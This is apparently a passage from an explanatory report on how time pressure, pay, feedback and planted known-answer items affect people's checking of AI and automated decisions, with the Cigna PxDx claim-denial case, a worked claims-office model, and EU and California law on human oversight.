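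The last explanation has some support, because people trusted their own conclusions too much. They would have done better by copying the AI whenever it rated a statement less than 33% or more than 69% likely to be true. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to give the AI enough weight would add only 0.1 points.

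The fact-checkers failed differently from the reviewers in Bastani and Cachon's contracting paradox, who accept too much because checking doesn't pay. The fact-checkers did check less when the AI was confident, but their main problem in those cases was rejecting correct answers. A larger accuracy bonus might have led them to check more without making them better at judging their own evidence.

Professionals may make different mistakes. In earlier work, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in their own readings. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice.

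In the second stage, another 2,000 people judged statements with and without the AI's estimates. Seeing the estimates reduced their effort by 9% to 11%, depending on the measure, but raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. The drop in effort barely affected the quality of what people found out for themselves, except on statements that the AI was confident were false. So when the AI's advice is useful, lower effort doesn't reliably mean worse results.

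The best arrangement let the AI decide alone when it was confident and gave people the rest, along with its estimates. This was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. It would also reduce the bonus needed to get people to check. If a check costs $0.50 and catches 80% of errors, a $1.25 bonus is enough on items where the AI is wrong half the time. Knowledge at Wharton similarly recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. But under this arrangement nobody would check the AI's confident answers, so any errors in them would get through.

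Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of using a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right on 86.4% of statements when it could search the web. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but this would add only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's own accuracy. If people judged every statement with Sol's estimate in view, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to an estimate from Sol as they did to the same estimate from GPT-4o.

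### Pride, dismissal and liability

Many reviewers check AI output without a bonus for each item. Some take pride in their work, and others worry about losing their job or being sued. Bonus calculations usually leave out these motives, although Huang and colleagues' model could include them in the worker's loss from failure.

Some of these motives also weaken as errors become rarer. Suppose losing a job would cost a reviewer $20,000, and each missed error has a 1 in 200 chance of leading to dismissal. A missed error then costs the reviewer $100 on average. If 1% of outputs are wrong, checking is worthwhile when a missed error costs at least $62.50, so the reviewer would check without a bonus. If only 0.1% were wrong, a missed error would have to cost $625, and the risk of dismissal would no longer be enough to make checking worthwhile.

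Pride in catching mistakes works the same way, since a reviewer might go months without finding one. Pride in doing each check properly gives a reviewer the same reason to check however rare errors are. Knowledge at Wharton warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but offers no measurements. The fact-checkers' effort on statements the AI gave with high confidence suggests that money is not the only motive, at least over a session of less than an hour.

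The law can put pressure on the employer as well as the reviewer. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds, in a theoretical model, that making the operators of an AI system liable for the harm it causes can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. An operator who finds monitoring too expensive might pay for the damage instead.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the number of times a radiologist reviewed a case affects how people judge the radiologist's legal liability for an error made while using AI. This could give radiologists a reason to review a case again even when the AI is very unlikely to be wrong, but a second review recorded for legal protection may not be careful.

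## Immediate feedback from items with known answers

Researchers can easily tell people after each decision whether they were right, but employers rarely can. A bank may wait years to find out whether a loan was sound. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, point out that some outcomes are never known, such as how a rejected applicant would have done at a college. An employer who wants to give reviewers immediate feedback therefore has to mix items with known answers into the work. Employers can attach bonuses to these items, as in the scheme that pays reviewers for correcting planted errors, but the items also change how people judge the rest of what they see.

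### Why people miss rare targets

Known-answer items affect how common errors seem, and people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into blasts (cancerous cells) and other cells. When only 10% of the cells were blasts, students missed 51.1% of them, although they knew the percentage in advance. Majority votes of seven students seemed to do even worse, because voting makes the result less accurate when most voters are wrong.

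In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) discuss three possible reasons why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People may stop searching sooner, demand more evidence before they call something a target, or look less at things that resemble one.

Demanding more evidence when blasts are rare is partly sensible. If a picture looks as much like a blast as like a healthy cell, the chance that it is a blast is 50% when half of all cells are blasts, but 10% when only 10% are. In the second case, someone who wants as many right answers as possible should call every such picture "healthy", and will miss every blast that looks ambiguous. This is a poor policy if a missed blast does much more harm than a false alarm.

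The effect is also hard to eliminate. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which neither making people wait before answering nor showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at solved the problem.

### Changing the mix on a labelling platform

Epping and colleagues tested whether feedback could reduce these misses on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images in contests for prizes. The 290 participants judged blood cells with no time limit. Two thirds of the images represented the real work, with 20% blasts and no feedback. The other third were known-answer images, for which people saw the correct answer as soon as they responded. Blasts made up 20% of the known-answer images for 150 participants, the same as in the real work, and 50% for the other 140.

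When 20% of the cells in the feedback were blasts, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the real work and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the other cells. When 50% were blasts, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, and the two error rates became much closer. Epping and colleagues show the size of this change only in a graph.

More balanced error rates do not necessarily mean fewer errors. In 1,000 images with 200 blasts, lowering the miss rate by 10 points catches 20 more blasts, while raising the false-alarm rate by 10 points adds 80 false alarms. People seem to have become more willing to answer "blast" in general.

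Everyone in this experiment got feedback, so it tests the mix of known-answer items, not feedback itself. The balanced mix also raised the share of blasts among all the images people saw from 20% to 30%. And because the prizes depended only on the known-answer images, the balanced mix gave anyone trying to win a reason to judge each image as if blasts were as common as other cells.

The researchers also used the known-answer images to correct people's answers afterwards. About half of the participants had given a probability instead of a yes or no, so the researchers could compare their estimates with the truth. When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, correcting each person's estimates separately raised individual misses to about 60%. The researchers then averaged nine people's corrected estimates for each image, but the averages were still much too low. For example, about three quarters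 of the images with an average estimate between 29% and 43% were blasts. After the researchers corrected the averages as well, the group missed about 9% of blasts, with about 3% false alarms, while groups of nine who answered yes or no missed 28%. This method needs several opinions on each item, whereas many AI outputs get only one reviewer.

These workers labelled images themselves and did not review an AI's output, but the experiment suggests that an employer's choice of known-answer items can change how people treat the rest of their work. If half of those items contained AI errors, reviewers would get the impression that the AI was much worse than it is, and would probably reject more output in general. If the AI is usually right, the extra false flags could easily outnumber the extra errors caught. Epping and colleagues advise employers to choose the feedback mix to counter people's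 biases, but to measure performance on a separate set of items that matches the real work.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports also use known-answer items. Software called threat image projection inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners at once whether they caught them. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that this software makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to attend further training.

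There is little public evidence on whether the system helps screeners find real threats. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted it, compared with those that had not. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified. Real threats are also so rare that a detection rate for them would be hard to measure.

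Becker and colleagues studied the same idea in the laboratory with a much simpler search. In their last experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared on 10% of the ordinary screens, and students never got feedback on those screens. In one block, the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that always contained a target, which was the same letter on 80% of them. About half of the students got feedback on the extra screens.

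On the ordinary screens, students found the letter that appeared often in the extra screens 78.9% of the time, up from 70.5%. They found the other letter 69.9% of the time, up from 66.9%, a gain that could easily be chance. The gains did not differ significantly between students who got feedback and students who didn't. Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra screens, which doubled the share of screens with a target from 20% to 40%, worked mainly by making targets seem more common.

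Students in the feedback group found more targets overall (75.1% against 68.0%), which the researchers attribute partly to motivation. But these figures include the block without extra screens, in which nobody got feedback, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The researchers still recommend feedback, because students without it missed about 30% of the extra targets and never learned those targets were there.

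False alarms stayed below 2% in this experiment but rose in the blood-cell experiment. A likely reason is that a T is unmistakable once found, while people can remain unsure about a blast even after a long look. Known-answer items may therefore improve detection with few extra false alarms when errors are hard to find but easy to recognise.

However, in an earlier experiment where all the extra screens showed the same one of the two letters, the benefit did not extend to the other letter. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that people looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the extra screens. An airport that mostly inserts images of guns might therefore make its screeners better at finding guns but not bombs. Reviewers whose known-answer items mostly contain wrong dates might learn to check dates and little else. Real weapons may have more in common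 than a T and an O, which the researchers chose to be as different as possible.

### What feedback teaches people about the AI

The students and labellers in these experiments had no AI advice, but Jones and colleagues tested the effect of feedback alone on people who did. In their third experiment, 420 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then reconsidered five of them with an AI assistant. Some discussed each question with the assistant, while others only saw a line stating its answer. The assistant answered the first four questions either all correctly or all incorrectly. Half of the groups learned the correct answer after each question.

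The fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The assistant now gave the wrong answer, and the table shows how often students switched to it.

| Assistant's record and form of advice | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Four right, conversation | 67% | 38% |
| Four wrong, conversation | 21% | 48% |
| Four right, answer only | 25% | 19% |
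| Four wrong, answer only | 6% | 16% |

Feedback protected students from an assistant with a bad record but made them more vulnerable to one with a good record. Both differences in the conversations are too large to be easily explained by chance. The fifth question was new, so the first four answers are unlikely to have taught students how to solve it. Feedback must have worked mainly by changing their view of the assistant.

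Most AI systems at work have a good record, so feedback on a representative sample will usually be reassuring. In these conversations, four correct answers seem to have been enough to make people less careful. When students saw only the assistant's answer, the difference after a good record was small (25% against 19%) and could be due to chance. Many reviewers read a finished output rather than argue with a chatbot, so the risk may be lower for them.

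Lu and Yin found that without feedback, people judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. Online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again, giving their own answer before seeing an AI's. In the first experiment, with 301 workers, the AI was right on 70% of the first 20 cases for everyone. The researchers chose cases on which most people felt sure of the same answer, and had the AI agree with that answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the worker. On ten later cases, workers followed the AI more if it had agreed with them more often, whether its new predictions were right or wrong.

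Agreement with a reviewer's own answers is a poor way to judge an AI, because an AI that shares the reviewer's mistakes will seem accurate. In the second experiment, 466 workers learned after the first 20 cases that the AI had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. How much they relied on the AI after that depended on the figure they were given, and how often it had agreed with them earlier made no clear difference.

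An employer could estimate the AI's overall accuracy from known-answer items and easily share the figure with reviewers, but it doesn't show which outputs are wrong. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, the pattern was similar whether the AI was right or wrong, so the figure mainly changed how much people deferred to it. The figure can also mislead if the sample is small. An AI that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in 20 cases, and reviewers who saw that result would conclude that it was perfect.

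### Giving up a rule that works

Incentives and feedback can also lead people to abandon good advice. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, asked people to predict which of 20 students had won honours from their grades. In the version that Camerer and Hogarth (1999) describe in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, the researchers gave people a simple formula, told them it was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat.

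People who earned nothing for accuracy mostly used the formula and got 66% right, while people who earned $0.10 per prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. Everyone would have scored 70% by following the formula every time.

Overruling the formula a few times is enough to produce these scores. Suppose people could not tell when the formula was wrong, so that each time they overruled it, their chance of being right fell from 70% to 30%. A score of 66% would then mean overruling it for two of the 20 students, and a score of 63% for three or four. The pay would have led people to overrule it only once or twice more.

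Camerer and Hogarth report that Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, got the same result when people predicted bond ratings. In the paper's subtitle, Ashton calls the effects of incentives, feedback and having to justify a decision "paradoxical".

Later researchers also cite Arkes for evidence that feedback on outcomes can make people's predictions less consistent, and therefore less accurate, in tasks that involve a lot of chance. A formula that is right 70% of the time gets six students in 20 wrong. Someone who sees each error may look for a reason, although there may not be one, and adjust their approach. Camerer and Hogarth list overreacting to feedback as one way incentives can hurt performance.

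Pay and feedback together had the opposite effect on the reasoning puzzles. People could use simple arithmetic to spot the chatbot's wrong answers, but they had no similar way to spot the formula's mistakes about honours.

### Which errors people can learn to catch

Larrick and Feiler explain in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people need immediate and accurate feedback to learn from experience, but that it helps only if the task is predictable. For a reviewer, the AI's errors therefore have to follow a pattern the reviewer can see. If an AI often reads a handwritten 7 as a 1, a clerk who misses this twice and is told each time will know to check for it.

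Suppose an AI predicts which borrowers will repay, and nothing in the file distinguishes the 10% of cases it gets wrong. A loan officer can learn only how often the AI fails from feedback on those cases. The feedback may even do harm if an officer who has just seen a failure overrules the next few predictions, most of which are right. Telling the officer the AI's overall accuracy would be safer than telling them whether each prediction was right.

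Some errors follow no pattern but are easy to check for. An AI might miscopy a digit from one invoice in 100, with no sign of which one. A reviewer can catch the error by comparing the copied number with the original, but has to stay willing to do so. If the reviewer got feedback on ten invoices a day, with errors at the natural rate, they would see one error about every two weeks, and nearly all the feedback would make checking seem unnecessary. Planting more errors among those ten would make errors seem more common. The letter-search results suggest that this would help if the planted errors resembled the real ones.

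## Claims review at work: setting the time, the pay and the feedback

In March 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum published rare figures on how quickly professionals at a large company approved a computer's proposed decisions. Their report, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, was based on internal documents and interviews with former staff. According to the report, doctors working for Cigna, an American health insurer, refused to pay more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours.

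### What Cigna's system did

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It uses a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that justify each one. After treating a patient, a doctor sends Cigna a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis. If the list allows that combination, Cigna pays automatically. If it doesn't, the software proposes a denial, and a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, signs it.

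In an undated statement, Cigna says that PxDx covers about 50 inexpensive procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it processes. The medical directors therefore see only proposed denials, never the claims that PxDx wrongly approves.

Cigna also says the system involves no AI, machine learning or algorithms. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to decide whether some services were medically necessary, but again denied that it was an "algorithm". Most programmers would call a rule for matching codes an algorithm, though a very simple one that learns nothing from data. The medical directors were still in the same position as someone reviewing an AI's output, because a machine proposed a decision and they had to accept or reject it.

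The main dispute is about what the doctors did before signing. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed denials in batches without opening patient files, and one said it took 10 seconds to sign 50. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Cigna called ProPublica's description incorrect. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their case, Cigna's lawyers say medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. They call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but don't offer another.

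An average of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't show how long doctors spent on each one. The average would be about the same if they signed nearly all the claims unread, at 0.2 seconds each (50 claims in 10 seconds), and spent a minute on one claim in 60.

More time might not have helped the medical directors. In one of ProPublica's cases, Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and decided that the test had been necessary. The software may have applied Cigna's list correctly. A medical director who saw only the codes and the policy would have had much the same information as the software, and could not have found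 the mistake even with ten minutes to look.

Nobody outside Cigna can calculate what share of wrong denials its medical directors catch. ProPublica's figures count signed denials, so they don't show how many of those denials were wrong or how often a doctor refused to sign. Appeals are a poor guide to how many were wrong, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Some people pay the bill to avoid the trouble of appealing, and others may never get one, since Cigna (2023) says that doctors in its network should not bill patients for claims denied this way.

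For the same reason, appeals give reviewers very little feedback. If 5% of people appeal, the company learns nothing from the other 95%. The feedback can also come late. Van Terheyden's final decision came seven months after his blood test.

The fast reviews also made it profitable to deny small claims. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor looked at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list and estimated this would save $2.4 million a year by denying 17,800 claims. That is about $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review would have cost. Cigna says such savings go to its clients, mainly employers, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

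### Scorecards for speed

ProPublica also reported that medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they cleared PxDx cases. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months.

Rucker and Armstrong (2024) described similar pressure on other kinds of review in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*. Debby Day, a former medical director, told them her bosses cared more about speed than about being right. According to a passage quoted in Angry Bear's *Click and close*, Cigna assigned each task a "handle time", which was four minutes for deciding whether to approve treatment in advance. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, while Day and others said it was the most they were supposed to take.

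According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading*, Day also said that speed affected raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors.

Agreeing with a proposed denial was also quick. Nurses prepared the cases that Day reviewed, and according to an extract on the website beSpacific, a doctor could deny a claim by cutting and pasting the nurse's wording. Day instead read guidelines, studies and patient records, and cleared fewer cases than many colleagues. These cases did not go through PxDx, but anyone who checked a recommendation thoroughly had more work and a worse score for speed.

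### Where the lawsuit stands

Six patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and their case has since narrowed. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of them, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

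Judge Drozd let the central complaint continue. The patients say that their plans promised a decision by a medical director and that Cigna let software decide instead. Cigna replied that doctors had used the software, so doctors had made the decisions. Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of the plans, writing that it would allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had only pushed a button, because at this stage a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true.

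Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to *Joint Stipulation* (2026), a filing in which both sides asked for more time. On 30 October, Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the patients had asked the court to let them represent 3 million people. Cigna's response is due in January 2027 under the proposed timetable. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

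### Lack of time in other jobs

Some people in other jobs also say they lack time to check AI output. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in knowledge work. PPC Land's *Study reveals complex shift in workplace critical thinking due to AI tools* reports that 44 of them (14%) named lack of time as a barrier to evaluating the output thoroughly. More of them, 83 (26%), said that trusting and relying on the AI discouraged them from thinking critically about the output.

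These are people's own explanations, and people may not know why they skipped a check. Someone who trusts the AI may never notice being short of time, because checking doesn't seem necessary. The survey also can't show whether the 44 would have caught more errors with more time.

### Ten thousand files and 56 hours

An employer who can't pay for a full check of every file has to decide how to use the hours available. Imagine a claims office where an AI proposes decisions on 10,000 files a day and gets 3% of them wrong, or 300 files. A full check takes 90 seconds, so checking every file would take 250 hours. The office has about 56 hours, from eight people working seven hours each. It can spend 20 seconds on every file, or fully check 2,222 files and accept the AI's decisions on the rest.

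Assume that reviewers catch 20% of errors in 20 seconds and 70% in 90 seconds.

| | Hours | Files checked | Errors caught (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds on every file | 56 | 10,000 | 60 |
| 90 seconds on 2,222 random files | 56 | 2,222 | 47 |
| 90 seconds on 2,222 files with half of the errors | 56 | 2,222 | 105 |
| 90 seconds on every file | 250 | 10,000 | 210 |

Whether the longer checks catch more depends on how well the office chooses the files. If *S* is the share of all errors that are in the chosen files, selective checking does better when

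0.70 × *S* > 0.20

or when *S* is more than about 29%. The chosen files are 22% of the total, so they only need to be slightly worse than average. An error rate of 3.9% among them, compared with 3% overall, would be enough. The AI's own confidence might identify such files, as might unusual combinations of codes or a new version of a form.

The answer depends on the assumed detection rates. If reviewers could catch 40% of errors in 20 seconds, the files chosen for longer checks would need to hold 57% of the errors. If they caught only 10%, even longer checks of randomly chosen files would beat a quick look at everything. The experiment by Rastogi and colleagues gives reason to be cautious about such assumptions. Their participants caught 48% of planted errors in 10 seconds and 67% in 25. At those rates, an office with time for 10 seconds per file would catch more errors by checking 40% of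 its files for 25 seconds each, instead of all of them for 10, only if those files held at least 72% of the errors.

So the office should measure both rates before choosing. It should also use a small part of its time to check random files from the group that nobody would otherwise check. If half of the errors are in that group, about 2% of its files are wrong, and a daily sample of 200 would contain about four errors. One day's sample is too small to show much, but a month's would show whether the AI had started making confident mistakes.

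### Setting up the checks

Several other choices affect how many errors the eight reviewers catch. The evidence for them varies a lot, and hardly any of it comes from people who review AI output for a living.

| Choice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| No countdown on the screen | Experiments, mostly with online workers, with mixed results (Swaroop and colleagues, Shaw and Nave) |
| First judgment before the AI's advice | An experiment with online workers under time pressure (Swaroop and colleagues) |
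| No extra work for flagging | One large experiment with online workers (Beck and colleagues), which clearly changed false flags but not missed errors |
| No pay or ranking by volume | Inference |
| Pay for caught errors, less a charge for false flags | Theory and simulated reviewers (Yin and colleagues) |
| Known-answer items with feedback | Experiments on blood cells and letter searches (Epping and colleagues, Becker and colleagues), without AI advice |

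**Time.** The office should plan its staffing around an average of ninety seconds per file. A ninety-second limit on each file would force reviewers to abandon the difficult ones, where a longer look might matter most. The office can control the workload by giving each person about 278 files a day. New reviewers should probably get fewer, because the alien-patient experiments suggest that people keep their early habits, although those experiments lasted only minutes.

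**The order of the advice.** When the clock was visible, the alien doctors took 14 seconds longer per patient if they decided before seeing the advice. With the same delay, claims reviewers could check only about 1,920 files instead of 2,222 in the same time. To catch as many errors, they would have to raise their detection rate from 70% to about 81%, or slightly less if the office dropped the least suspicious files. A 15-point rise like the alien doctors' would be enough. But the alien doctors were in a hurry, and the order made no reliable difference without the clock, so an office that gives people 90 seconds should test this arrangement before adopting it.

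It would also need to hide the AI's answer properly, because a draft denial letter already in the file would show the reviewer what the AI advised.

**Flagging.** Accepting and rejecting the AI's decision should each take one click, and a second team should correct the flagged files. But the same experiment suggests that people raise more false flags when flagging is easy. If false flags rose by 5 percentage points, the second team would get about 100 extra files a day. At five minutes each, those files would take more than eight hours, which the office must budget for.

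**Pay by volume.** None of the experiments described here compared pay per file with pay per hour, but pay per file rewards speed. At 20 cents per file, a reviewer who takes 90 seconds on each earns $8 an hour, and one who takes 20 seconds earns $36. Ranking reviewers by speed could have a similar effect if they think it influences their raises, whatever the employer says the ranking is for.

An hourly wage gives reviewers no direct reason to rush, but also none to look carefully. The office can partly fix this by paying a bonus for each confirmed error, real or planted. It can tell which flags were right because the second team examines every one.

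Suppose a real check costs a reviewer effort worth 20 cents more than a glance, and raises the detection rate from 20% to 70%. If the chosen files contain half of the AI's errors and the office plants another 44, nearly 9% of them have something to find. By the checking inequality, the bonus has to be at least

$0.20 / (0.087 × 0.50) = about $4.60

The reviewers would catch about 136 errors a day, so the bonuses would cost about $620.

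The charge for a false flag should be much lower than $3.33, the cost of five minutes of a colleague's time at $40 an hour. If an uncaught error costs $50, a file is worth flagging when it is more than about 7% likely to be wrong ($3.33 / $50). A charge of about 33 cents gives reviewers the same threshold. If they had to pay the full $3.33, they would flag only files that seemed at least 42% likely to be wrong.

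In an insurance office, the bonus for catching a wrong denial must be the same as for catching a wrong payment. Otherwise it would reward staff for denying or approving claims. The second team should not earn more for confirming errors either.

**Feedback.** With 44 planted errors a day, each reviewer would see five or six and learn immediately whether they had caught each one. Some should be findable only by opening the patient's record. The errors must also come from closed cases, or the software must remove them before a decision goes out, so that no patient receives a denial because of a planted error.

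Reviewers could become too suspicious if they get feedback only on planted errors, as the blood-cell experiment suggests. The office could include correct files among the known-answer items and tell reviewers the AI's real error rate, but nobody has shown that these steps would be enough to prevent that.

### Measuring the result

Planted errors also let the office measure the detection rate. If reviewers catch a share *d* of *n* planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

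1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*) / *n*)

With 200 planted errors and a detection rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 64% and 76%. At 44 planted errors a day, the office would have this estimate within a week.

Without planted errors, it would take much longer. At an error rate of 3%, the office would have to work out the right answer for about 6,700 files to cover 200 real errors. That would take 167 hours at 90 seconds per file, and a single check would still miss 30% of the errors.

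Two hundred errors are enough to tell a 20% detection rate from a 70% one, but not to choose between two good arrangements. If the office compared showing the advice before the first judgment with showing it after, using 200 planted errors for each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 points. To have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference, it would need about 1,300 planted errors for each arrangement, which would take roughly 12 working weeks in total at 44 a day.

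One week's figures are too imprecise to rank people. Each reviewer would have seen only about 25 planted errors, which gives a margin of error of 18 percentage points. Someone who caught 60% might be better at catching errors than a colleague who caught 80%.

The formula also treats every planted error as an independent test. With only eight reviewers, one unusually careless person can shift the result, so the uncertainty about how future staff would perform is larger than the formula gives. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, the measured detection rate will be too high, however many errors are planted. The office can check for this by having experts carefully recheck a random sample of files that reviewers accepted.

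It should measure false flags at the same time, which is easier because the second team examines every flag.

### When to do without a reviewer

Sometimes the office would do better to let the AI decide alone, and one reason is that checking can cost more than the damage it prevents. At an assumed $40 an hour per reviewer, the 56 hours cost about $2,200 a day before bonuses and the second team's time. Selective checking that catches 105 errors then costs about $21 per error, compared with $37 per error for a quick look at everything. Extending the real checks to every file would catch another 105 errors for about $7,800 more, or $74 each. If the average error does $50 of damage, selective checking is worth paying for but full checking isn't. At $15, neither is. The damage has to include the patient's losses, which an insurer may be tempted to leave out.

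False flags are another reason, at least where the reviewer's decision is final. If the AI is right 97% of the time, reviewers improve on it only if their detection rate is more than 32 times their false-flag rate. Reviewers who catch 20% of the AI's errors can wrongly reject no more than about 0.6% of its correct decisions, while those who catch 70% can reject up to about 2.2%.

Selective checking makes this easier. If the 2,222 chosen files contain half of the errors, nearly 7% of those files are wrong. Reviewers who catch 70% of those errors would do more good than harm as long as they wrongly rejected fewer than about 5% of the correct files.

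A reviewer also won't make decisions more accurate if they see only information the AI has already used and judge it no better than the AI does. The office should then either give them the patient's file or stop paying for the review. An employer might still keep such a reviewer to have someone to blame for mistakes.

These calculations treat both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. In health insurance, a wrong denial can leave a sick person with a bill, while a wrong payment costs the insurer or its client money. The office could therefore let the AI approve claims on its own and have people review only the denials, as long as it still checked a sample of the approvals.

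### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum time for human oversight. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Reviewers who get 1.2 seconds per decision could argue that they lack that support, but neither article mentions time per case, quotas or pay.

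These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act might not cover the imagined claims office. Annex III includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, and AI that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits and healthcare. It does not list a private insurer's decisions on individual claims. The Act's preamble also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act probably would not cover simple code matching like PxDx.

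California's law is more specific. Section 1367.01 of its Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. The patients suing Cigna rely on this rule. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, added that AI, algorithms and other software tools may not deny care on that ground. The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Because the law covers "other software tools", an insurer gains little by arguing that its system is not an algorithm.

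The section limits how long an insurer may take to decide, for example to 30 days when the treatment has already happened, but it sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't regulate reviewers' pay. California's insurance regulations do call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and Dave Jones, a former state insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that he found it hard to see how a review lasting seconds could comply.

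In California, then, the imagined office would have to include every medical denial the AI proposed in its selective checks. If the AI proposed to deny 1,500 of the 10,000 claims, qualified reviewers would need 37.5 hours to spend 90 seconds on each, assuming that was long enough to consider the patient's history. The office would have about 18 hours left to check 722 other files. If the AI proposed 3,000 denials, reviewing them would take 75 hours, and the office would have to hire more reviewers or pay some of the doubtful claims.
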